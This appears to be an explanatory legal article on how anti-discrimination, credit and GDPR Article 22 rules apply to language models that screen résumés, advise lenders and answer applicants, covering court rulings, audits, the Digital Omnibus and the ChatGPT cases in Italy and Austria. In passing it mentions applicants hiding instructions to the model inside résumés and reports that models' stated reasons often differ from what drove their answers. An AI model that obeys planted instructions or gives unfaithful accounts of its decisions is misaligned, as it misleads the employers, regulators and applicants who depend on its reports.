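# How automated-decision and anti-discrimination laws written before language models are being applied to them

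## What the older laws assume, and how a language model differs

Employers, lenders and landlords have for decades used files, formulas and software to help them decide whom to accept. Legislators in the United States and Europe have regulated this practice since the 1960s. Some of the laws forbid discrimination, whether a person or a machine does the sorting. Others give people rights, such as the right to learn the reasons, when they are subject to a report, a score or an automated refusal. All of these laws predate November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and brought language models into general use. A language model is a system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to a written instruction, called a prompt. A chat model is a language model that people use through conversation. Language models now rank job applicants, advise loan officers and answer prospective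 tenants, and courts and regulators are deciding how far the older laws apply to them. Many of the leading disputes concern tools that are only partly chat models, or not chat models at all.

### The laws and their purposes

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to promote the accuracy, fairness and privacy of the personal information that credit bureaus assemble, according to the privacy group EPIC's *The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA)*. Congress noted in the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and statement of purpose* that an "elaborate mechanism" had developed for evaluating people's credit worthiness, character and general reputation. The act regulates consumer reports, which contain information about a person that a reporting agency supplies for use in decisions on credit, insurance, employment and similar matters.

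The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 originally barred lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976, Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin and age, and required lenders to tell refused applicants why. Under the U.S. Code's *Scope of prohibition*, a lender's statement meets that requirement only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

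Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and Congress later passed separate acts on age (1967) and disability (1990). The Fair Housing Act of 1968 similarly prohibits discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of homes. It therefore overlaps with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act on mortgages, and Nolo's *Do Lenders Have to Tell You Why You Are Denied Credit?* lists the two as the main federal laws against credit discrimination.

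Lawyers divide discrimination claims into two kinds. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, as when a lender marks applicants down for being women. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, and the claimant does not need to show intent. For example, a minimum height for a desk job excludes more women than men for no good reason.

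The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, authorising legislation and explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The United Kingdom, which inherited the article, has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*.

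New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated employment decision tool (AEDT) unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates in advance. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023.

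### A recruiter and 200 résumés

Suppose a recruiter has 200 applications for one kind of post, 100 from men and 100 from women. The recruiter pastes the résumés and the job advertisement into a general chat model and asks for the best 40. The model returns 40 names with a sentence of praise for each. The recruiter skims the list, invites all 40 to a phone interview and never opens the other 160 files.

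The example is invented, but Castleman (2026) observes in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* that many organisations screen résumés with general-purpose models that nobody has adapted to the task.

A language model ranks job applicants by generating text, not by applying a formula built for ranking. *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models* (Pesch 2025) gives a lawyer's account of how such models work. Developers give a neural network incomplete sentences and adjust its parameters until it predicts the missing words well. They then refine it on questions and answers or on human feedback. The finished model generates text that is statistically likely given the prompt. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely words appear, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model has no fixed purpose, so it can rank résumés, draft rejection letters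 or translate a menu.

### Four assumptions

Anti-discrimination law assumes that discrimination can be traced to a specific decision by a specific entity using identifiable criteria (*Epistemic Subordination*, 2026, following the legal scholar Towfigh). It therefore assumes that someone can locate the decision and list the factors behind it. New York's audit law also assumes that the tool stays the same between audits and that its output is something an auditor can count.

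The older laws assume that someone can locate a decision. Article 22 applies to "a decision". The credit statute applies to "adverse action", which Congress defined as a denial or revocation of credit, a change in existing terms, or a refusal of roughly the amount or terms requested. A conventional scoring system usually has a moment that fits these words, when a score falls below a cut-off or an officer signs a form.

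It is harder to say when the recruiter's 160 applicants lost their chance. The model named 40 people without rejecting anyone, and the recruiter then rejected the other 160 without reading about them. The decision could date from the prompt, the list or the invitations, and the choice matters under Article 22. An automated decision is one that software makes without meaningful human involvement. Such involvement requires a person with the authority, information and time to change the outcome, so a quick skim may not be enough. A model can also influence a decision without proposing one. If it summarises a loan file and leaves out the applicant's recent promotion, the loan officer who reads the summary still decides, but from incomplete information. The issue is less difficult in employment discrimination law, because an employer is responsible for its selection practices whether a person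 or software carries them out.

The older laws were written for tools whose output can be counted. New York's law applies to tools that issue "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each group and divides it by the rate for the most-selected group, which gives the impact ratio. Federal guidelines on employee selection use similar arithmetic. Under their four-fifths rule, a rate below 80% of the highest group's points to adverse impact, and the employer then has to show that the procedure is job-related (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*).

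This calculation works well for the recruiter's list. If the list names 25 men and 15 women, the selection rates are 25% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.60. If the recruiter had instead asked for a paragraph on each applicant and then chosen alone, the model would have produced 200 paragraphs and no selection rate, even though the tone of those paragraphs might have decided who was chosen.

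Even when a language model gives a score, its judgment depends on the form of the question. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four models 210 résumés with known qualifications and asked for judgments in six forms, including a yes or no, a score out of 100 and a ranking. For a software engineering post, one model's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. When asked for a yes or no, the same model shortlisted every version every time. An audit of its scores would therefore have different findings from an audit of its shortlist.

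A yearly audit makes sense if the tool an employer uses in December is the same one the auditor tested in January. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that hiring rules assume static systems of this kind and give no guidance on whether a small update calls for a new assessment. With a language model, it is also harder to define the tool in the first place. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of the whole configuration, including the screening rules, the prompt and the form of the answer, rather than of the model alone. On that view, two recruiters at one company who word their prompts differently are using different tools, each of which exists only once its prompt is written.

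Results can also change without any change to the model. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording and layout of résumés but not the qualifications. One model reversed 29.6% of its choices between paired candidates, and another reversed 41.4%. Both are small, older open models, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current ones. But the newer models in the experiment by Roy and colleagues had a related weakness, as all four picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. Those researchers also ran each résumé through each model 20 times to allow for variation between calls, even though they had set the temperature to zero.

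If the recruiter ran the screening again, or submitted the same files in another order, and got 22 men and 18 women, the impact ratio would be 0.82 and the list would meet the four-fifths threshold.

Suppliers also change their models. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models to act as venture investors and decide how much, if anything, to invest in the same startup pitch while the founder's name and university varied. Of the four models tested in the first round, in September 2025, only one was still available under the same name and by the same route a year later. Providers had retired two, and a hosting platform had withdrawn another. When Facchini gave the remaining model exactly the same prompts, the overall pattern across nine measured effects had shifted by more than chance would explain, though no single effect passed the strictest statistical test. The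 advantage for founders from elite universities persisted at about four fifths of its earlier size.

This result comes from one model used in venture capital, not hiring, so we can't infer from it how quickly a hiring audit becomes outdated. Facchini's reading of the providers' own documents is stronger evidence. Providers promise anywhere from no notice to six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, so no promise covers the full year for which a New York audit is valid. In the two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice, the provider had promised six months' notice and gave three. In October 2026, Google began routing requests for one model to its successor under the old name. Customers could learn of the change from a changelog but not from the model's answers.

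The older laws assume that someone can list the factors behind a decision. The credit statute permits an "empirically derived credit system" that considers age, provided that an elderly applicant's age is not "assigned a negative factor or value". The drafters evidently had in mind a scorecard that gives points for things like income and years at one address. A lender with a scorecard can see which entries lowered the applicant's score most and list them in a letter. The Fair Credit Reporting Act similarly defines a consumer report partly by its use as "a factor in establishing the consumer's eligibility". New York employers must tell candidates which "job qualifications and characteristics" an automated tool will use.

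A language model has a very large number of parameters, none of which is labelled as a factor such as "years of experience". Pesch concludes that one cannot trace elements of the output back to elements of the input with certainty. Every word the recruiter pastes is an input, including the applicant's name, a hobby, a gap between jobs, and any instruction to the model that an applicant has hidden in the text.

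Researchers can estimate which qualities a model favors by studying its outputs. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) infers a model's "implicit weights" from the scores it gives synthetic freelancer profiles, then repeats the exercise with rankings in case the logic changes with the task. These weights describe a tendency across many answers, but they do not explain why the model left a particular applicant off a list. The model would give reasons if the recruiter asked, but Roy and colleagues found that models' justifications often diverge from their decisions. The fluency of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful, meaning that it names what actually caused the output.

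### Four routes into a decision

How badly these assumptions fail depends a good deal on how the model came to be involved and on who is involved. The vendor is the company that supplies a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on people. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that older employment statutes assume the employer controls hiring from end to end. A deployer that buys its system is typically legally liable for it without being able to inspect it.

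A deployer may acquire a language model as part of a vendor's scoring product. Applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to collect and sort applications, now include language-model features that extract skills and job histories for matching, and the deployer may not have noticed them. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, advise employers to inventory AI features embedded in broader software as well as dedicated hiring tools. The older laws are easiest to apply to models acquired this way, because the product has a name, the vendor writes the prompt and can keep records, and the output is often a score. The main American lawsuits over hiring software concern vendors of this type.

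An employee may also use a chat model informally, as the recruiter does. The company that sells the model as a general service may not know that anyone is using it for hiring, and the employer may not know either. Nobody has commissioned an audit or notified the applicants, and the only record may be a conversation in the recruiter's account. The employer is still the deployer, because its own recruiter used the model to do its hiring.

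When a company uses a chatbot to answer applicants' questions, the model deals directly with the people the law protects. A prospective tenant might ask whether a landlord accepts housing vouchers, or a borrower might ask whether it is worth applying with a low income. A discouraging answer can stop them from applying at all. There is then no adverse action in the ordinary sense and no selection rate, and the only record is the transcript, if the company keeps one.

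Finally, the model may act as an agent, carrying out a series of steps in other software without a person approving each one. An agent told to fill the recruiter's vacancy could collect the résumés, rank them, book 40 interviews and send 160 rejections. A person might do no more than give the instruction. This comes closest to what Article 22 describes, but it is still hard to tell which step decided the outcome, because an early one, such as a search that missed someone's application, may have mattered more than the ranking. The routes can also combine. A vendor's tracking system may include a chatbot that questions candidates before the scoring starts, and candidates who give up at that stage will not appear in the scores that an auditor later examines.

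## GDPR Article 22: when a model's answer counts as a decision

Suppose the recruiter with the 200 résumés works in Rotterdam or Vienna. Article 22 of the GDPR then applies if the chat model's list of 40 names was, in substance, a decision made by software alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations bind national courts, explained the article's main terms in two judgments, from 2023 and 2025. Both judgments concern credit scores, so applying them to a language model requires some argument.

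### The elements of the article

Article 22 has three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. In hiring, the effect is the easiest to show. Guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, a group of Europe's data protection authorities, list decisions that deny someone an employment opportunity among those with a significant effect. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party in 2018, endorsed the guidelines. A phone interview is only a first step towards a job, but an applicant who is refused one can't go any further. The GDPR's preamble also gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, alongside the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

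In 2023, the Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that nobody needs to invoke individually. It sided with the authorities' guidelines, which said the article prohibits these decisions unless an exception applies. The long dispute over this arose because the article gives people "the right not to be subject to" such a decision. Some lawyers read this as a right that a person has to invoke, like the right to object to direct marketing, so that a company could automate these decisions until somebody complained.

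This matters to the recruiter's 160 rejected applicants, who don't know that a chat model read their files. A right they had to invoke would be of little use to them. Under a prohibition, the employer needs an exception before the recruiter pastes in the first résumé. A data protection authority can also act without a complaint, and the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

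The employer would have trouble finding an exception. One covers decisions necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The authorities' guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications and cannot practically identify suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically. That case is much harder to make for two hundred applications, which the recruiter could read in ten hours at three minutes each.

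Another exception covers decisions that EU or national law authorises, but that law must also protect the applicant's rights. The last exception covers explicit consent, which has to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board considers consent problematic in employment because of the imbalance of power, and an applicant who thinks they will lose the interview if they refuse has little real choice.

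Even where an exception applies, Article 22 has a stricter rule for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. A solely automated decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. The builder of a scorecard can leave those fields out, but a recruiter who pastes in whole résumés cannot easily do so, because résumés can mention church volunteering, union posts and years of sick leave. The Court has also interpreted the category broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of someone's partner could amount to processing sensitive data, because a reader could infer sexual orientation from it. It is less clear whether a decision rests on a fact merely because that fact was in the prompt, and an employer using a language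 model has no simple way to prove that the fact did not affect the decision.

If an employer relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it owes the applicant human intervention, and running the résumé through the model again would not count. The applicant may also express a point of view. The reviewer would have to look at the application afresh, and would need to find the file, the advertisement and some record of what the recruiter asked for.

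### From a credit score to a shortlist

Since the recruiter's employer probably cannot rely on an exception, the case depends mostly on whether the list was a solely automated decision. The Court's judgment on SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, bears directly on this question.

SCHUFA uses people's financial records to predict, as a percentage, how likely they are to pay their debts, and sells the score to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving SCHUFA's information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

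The Court rejected this defence on 7 December 2023 (C-634/21). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, and that a result with that much influence on the bank significantly affects the borrower.

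The Court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The bureau would not owe the borrower an explanation because it had made no decision, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the bureau calculated the score.

The recruiter drew strongly on the model's list in any ordinary sense of the words, inviting everyone on it and nobody else. An employer could make the weak objection that the model produced no output about the other 160 applicants, whereas SCHUFA had produced a figure for OQ. But picking the best 40 of 200 requires comparing them with the rest, and if the objection succeeded, any screening tool could fall outside Article 22 by displaying only the applicants it selected.

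A better objection is that SCHUFA passed its score to another company, while the recruiter used the model in-house. The gap that worried the Court is smaller here, because the same employer is responsible for both the ranking and the rejections. But the Court's reasoning does not depend entirely on having two companies. In December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to the public employment service, whose software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors had the final say on each jobseeker's support, and a lower court had thought this was enough to take the software outside Article 22. The higher court sent the case back for findings on how far the estimate determined the counsellors' decisions.

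Article 22 may apply to some applicants in a hiring round and not to others. If a model ranks 200 applicants without a cut-off, a recruiter might read from the top until 40 seem worth inviting, and stop at number 70. The recruiter has then considered and rejected 30 applicants, while the other 130 lost out because of their rank. Article 22 plausibly protects the 130 but not the 30.

Recommendations are harder to judge from outcomes alone. If a loan officer follows a model's advice to decline in 98 cases out of 100, the model may be right and the officer careful, or the officer may have stopped checking. An investigator would need to know what the officer read, how long the officer spent on each case and what happened in the two cases where the officer rejected the advice.

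A summary is further from the facts of SCHUFA. A model that condenses a loan file and omits the applicant's promotion hasn't predicted anything or proposed an outcome. Even an officer who relies on the summary completely is relying on a description rather than adopting a verdict, so the applicant probably has a better argument under the GDPR's separate duty of accuracy. The distinction is less clear when the summary evaluates the person. "Solid income, but a pattern of short-lived jobs" is close to a recommendation, and a busy officer could treat it as one.

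Vendors' scoring products are closest to the facts of the judgment, since one company produces the score and another relies on it. But SCHUFA was a controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation that determines why and how personal data are processed. Many hiring vendors call themselves processors, which handle data on a customer's instructions. If they are, the employer is responsible under Article 22 for both the score and its use. A vendor that uses applicants' data for its own purposes looks more like SCHUFA.

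### What counts as human involvement

An employer can avoid the prohibition by having a person make the decision, provided the person's role is real. According to the authorities' guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without influencing the result.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took this approach in April 2023 in a case brought by Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court concluded that the human contribution was not much more than symbolic, and that Article 22 therefore applied.

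In November 2023, Hamburg's data protection authority published a checklist on chatbots based on language models, advising that people rather than chatbots should make decisions with legal effects. It said employees who receive a chatbot's proposals need real discretion over whether to follow them. It warned that time pressure, short staffing, or a lack of transparency about how the system arrived at a proposal can leave an employee with no choice in practice but to follow it. After the SCHUFA judgment a few weeks later, the authority gave the pre-sorting of job applications by AI as an example of where the ruling would matter.

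In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on guidance about meaningful human intervention. The guidance covers the reviewer, the design of the technology and the process around them, so the reviewer's formal power to say no is only part of the test. A recruiter with authority to invite anyone may still have no practical way to disagree if the software shows 40 names and hides the rest. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a paper questioning common assumptions about human oversight, including the idea that adding a person is enough to make an automated system safe.

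The recruiter could now glance at each of the 160 rejected files for 20 seconds. This would take 53 minutes and give the employer something to show an investigator, but it may not change any outcomes, because the recruiter already knows that the model left these people out and has a sentence of praise from the model for each of the 40 it chose and nothing for anybody else. The review would be more convincing if the recruiter assessed a random sample of files before seeing the model's list, then compared the two sets of choices. If this sometimes moves applicants from the rejected pile to the interview list, the employer has evidence that the review works.

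A serious review uses up the time the model was meant to save. Reading the 160 files at three minutes each takes eight hours. Employers therefore have an incentive to keep the review brief, and Article 22 gives them a reason to describe it as thorough.

Agents make human involvement in a decision harder to identify, because the recruiter may only give the first instruction. A recruiter who chooses the criteria in advance has not reviewed any applicant's case. Approving 160 rejections with one click happens at the right time, but the recruiter can do it without considering any applicant individually. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office discussed the growth of automated decisions in a January 2026 report on agentic AI, and maintained that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they deploy use personal data.

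Regulators enforce these rules against ordinary automated systems. In September 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not adequately explaining why its software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing, even though they had asked for the reasons. The authority described decisions made by algorithms without human intervention, and its case did not depend on the type of software. A lender that let a language model make such refusals and explained them as poorly would be open to the same charge.

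### Explaining how the model was used

An organisation that makes solely automated decisions covered by Article 22 must tell people so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can also ask for this information afterwards under Article 15. The Court explained what "meaningful information" means in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

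An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun and Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated her as not creditworthy enough. She asked Dun and Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The dispute over its answer went through the Austrian authorities and courts until a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what Dun and Bradstreet had to tell her.

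The Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because a layperson could not use either to understand or contest the outcome. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company cannot refuse on the ground that its system is complicated. If it considers the information a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

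A lender with a scorecard can do this by telling the customer that two missed payments lowered the score by a certain amount and that the application would have passed without them. An employer that used a language model can describe the procedure if it has kept records of the prompt, the model's name and version, the settings, the documents the recruiter supplied and the answer. It would also have to say what the recruiter did next. A general account of how neural networks predict words would be as unhelpful to the applicant as the formula the Court ruled out.

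The principles are harder to explain, because the recruiter asked for the best 40 without defining "best", and the criteria the model applied are not written down. The Court required the principles *actually* applied. If the employer asks the model afterwards why it omitted the applicant and passes on the reply, the reply may give reasons that played no part in the result, because models' stated reasons often differ from what drove their answers.

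The employer could better meet the Court's standard by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. It could add the missing certificate to the résumé, or remove the career gap, and see whether the applicant makes the list. Because a model can give different answers to the same prompt, the employer would have to run both versions repeatedly, perhaps 50 times each, and report something like "with the certificate, you would have been selected in 31 runs out of 50, and without it in 12". The result would also depend on the other 199 résumés and their order, so the employer must keep those files and run other people's data through the model again for each applicant who asks. This would be an honest answer, though applicants may be surprised that the outcome depended partly on chance.

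This method also requires the model to still be available. A request for an explanation can arrive many months after the rejection, when the model may be gone, as three of Facchini's four models were after a year. An employer that uses a hosted chat model cannot promise to reproduce its decisions, and it has no access to the model's parameters if a court asks for them. This creates the same gap the Court identified in SCHUFA, because the employer must provide the explanation but depends on a company that knows more about the system and has no duty to provide one.

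Applicants have a right to this kind of explanation only if there was an automated decision within the meaning of Article 22, which gives employers another reason to insist that a person decided. If the recruiter's involvement was meaningful, an applicant can still ask for a copy of their personal data. For the 40, that would include the sentence of praise, because the Court has treated an examiner's comments on a candidate as the candidate's personal data (C-434/16, 2017). The model wrote nothing about the other 160 that the employer could hand over.

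### The Digital Omnibus

According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital law on 19 November 2025. The proposal included a new version of Article 22. The Commission had consulted the public that autumn on data rules, cookies, cyber incident reporting, the application of the AI Act and electronic identification, but had not listed automated decisions as a topic.

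The Commission's draft removed the words "right not to be subject to" and turned the three exceptions into a list of cases in which an organisation may take solely automated decisions. The Commission also wanted to allow a decision that is necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise" than by automated means alone. The stated purpose was legal certainty. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating position from June, records the Commission's assurance that it did not intend to weaken existing protections.

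AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The proposed text kept the three conditions, so the change from a prohibition to a set of permissions was partly a change of wording. But the Court had based its finding of a prohibition on the present article's wording and structure, so a new text would give companies a reason to reopen the dispute.

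The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, resisted the restructuring. The first compromise draft appeared to drop it, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By April, after several delegations had asked for it, the member state chairing the talks was proposing a text that kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions", as it explained in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). However, the chair kept the Commission's idea that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it, and set this out in recital 38, part of the preamble that explains the law.

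This would make a large difference to the recruiter. At present, the fact that somebody could read 200 résumés in ten hours is a strong argument that automation is unnecessary. Under the recital, it would no longer settle the matter. The Council of the EU's June draft also included a requirement that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions choose the less intrusive one. That requirement covers only the choice between automated solutions, not the choice between software and a human reader.

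It is then unclear what "necessary" still excludes. If the automation has to be necessary, an employer must show why it cannot decide without automation. If only the decision has to be necessary, almost any shortlist qualifies, because every employer with more applicants than interview slots has to choose. The prohibition would formally remain, but the contract exception would cover most hiring and lending. Applicants would keep their right to human intervention, but they would have to ask for it after the rejection.

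It therefore matters whether the relaxation is in Article 22 itself, where the Commission wanted it, or only in recital 38. The Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret EU laws but does not let them override the articles. If the relaxation is only in the recital, a court could still give the word "necessary" some force. It would have less freedom to do so if the relaxation were in the article.

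The Omnibus would also affect how people find out about automated decisions. The Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse, or charge for, requests for access to personal data made for purposes other than data protection. That could include a request from a rejected applicant who wants evidence for a discrimination claim. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers had used such requests to defend their rights. In April the Council of the EU described the test for refusing or charging as "abusive intention", which is narrower, since wanting to sue an employer is not in itself abusive. The June draft also created an exemption from the duty to inform people about the use of their data, but organisations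 that take automated decisions under Article 22 could not rely on it.

Ambassadors agreed the Council's position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (2026). They had failed to adopt a compromise two weeks earlier, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The April and June drafts are a good guide to what the member states wanted from Article 22, but the wording in the October text may differ. Other parts of the package changed considerably. For example, the April draft had dropped a proposed article on using personal data for AI, but *AI*, a statement from the privacy group noyb, criticises the version that the member states approved in October.

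The existing Article 22 remains in force in the meantime. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position. By late October it had not done so, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb, which published *Ranking*, analysed the amendments and found that 248 from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy. This is a campaign group's assessment, but it suggests that Parliament may not defend the current text as firmly as the Council did in the spring.

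The part of the package that deals with AI moved faster. It amends the AI Act of 2024, which classes systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems will have to keep logs, control the quality of their data and design for human oversight. Deployers will have to assign the oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The amendment postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

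For those 16 months, Article 22 applies without the AI Act duties that legislators meant to accompany it. Those duties apply to a high-risk system before it rejects anyone, and they still apply if a person signs off on the result. Article 22 imposes no equivalent duties for partly automated decisions. An employer whose recruiter actually reads the files complies with Article 22 however poor the model's ranking is, though the rest of the GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

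### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Council's compromise. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now generally make solely automated decisions with significant effects if it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It no longer has to fit the decision into one of the three exceptions.

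The act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". To judge this, organisations must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the result. European authorities reached a similar position through guidelines. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement counts as meaningful, so they could resolve the case of the 20-second glance without waiting for a court.

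If the recruiter worked in Leeds, the employer would therefore not need to prove that screening 200 résumés by machine was necessary for a contract. It could probably rely on its legitimate interest in hiring efficiently, after weighing this against the applicants' interests. It would have to give the applicants information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An employer that uses a chat model without telling applicants would fail the first of these requirements, and applicants who don't know about the decision cannot exercise the other rights.

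Parliament kept a stricter rule for sensitive data. An organisation may not take a significant, solely automated decision based "entirely or partly" on such data unless it has explicit consent, or unless the decision meets a contractual or legal condition and also serves a substantial public interest. The rule will seldom matter for a scorecard built on income and missed payments, but it may matter in almost every round of hiring where a language model reads whole résumés, because some applicant will have mentioned an illness, a union or a church. The British reform therefore helps builders of conventional scoring systems more than it helps recruiters who use language models. To benefit from the general permission, an employer would have to have a person or another program remove the sensitive details before the résumés reach the model.

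## The data protection cases against ChatGPT

Article 22 concerns decisions about people, so it mostly affects employers, lenders and others who act on a model's answers. The rest of the GDPR applies to anyone who processes personal data, including the company that trains the model. In their cases against ChatGPT, European authorities and campaigners have relied on the GDPR's general duties, which require a company to have a legal basis for using personal data, to tell people about it, to keep the data accurate, and to correct or erase it on request.

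### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an inquiry on its own initiative after press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March the authority temporarily prohibited OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there.

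Besides the bug, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people it was collecting their data. The regulator also saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train a model. Its other objections were that ChatGPT's answers about people were sometimes false and that OpenAI did not check whether users had reached its own minimum age of 13.

In April the Garante set conditions for lifting the block. OpenAI had to let people object to the use of their data, even if they had never used ChatGPT, and let them have false statements corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give Europeans a form for opting out of training. It also accepted erasure requests but told the Garante it could not yet correct errors. The service returned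 on 28 April.

### The fine and its annulment

The Garante ended its inquiry in November 2024 by fining OpenAI €15 million, and announced the fine that December. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach, had an inadequate privacy policy, lacked age checks and had not run a public information campaign the Garante ordered in 2023. It also found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training its models before it began. This is narrower than a finding that no legal basis could exist. The grounds for the fine did not include false answers about people, which had been one of the reasons for the block.

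OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period. In March 2025 a court in Rome suspended payment on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante had no power to make it.

Under the GDPR, a company with a base in the EU answers to one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment, for processing that affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no such base when it released ChatGPT. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified the company of its charges. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion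 of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision has already been made. The court added that separating ended violations from continuing ones would force judges to examine the substance of the violations before they knew which authority could pursue them.

ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not consider the others. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Under its reasoning, a foreign developer under investigation can move the case to another country by opening a subsidiary there before the final decision.

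The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is subtitled "A Lot of Noise, One Fine, Zero Survivors". That count omits the €5 million fine that the Garante imposed in 2025 on the American company behind Replika, a companion chatbot. But the Garante's decision against OpenAI was the only final penalty over ChatGPT.

### False statements about real people

The privacy group noyb has focused on the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers about people, which the fine did not address. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI had told him that it could not correct the date, and that it could block the answer only by also blocking other information about him. According to noyb, OpenAI also failed to answer his request for the data it held on him. The Austrian authority passed the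 complaint to Ireland, where it was still pending in March 2025.

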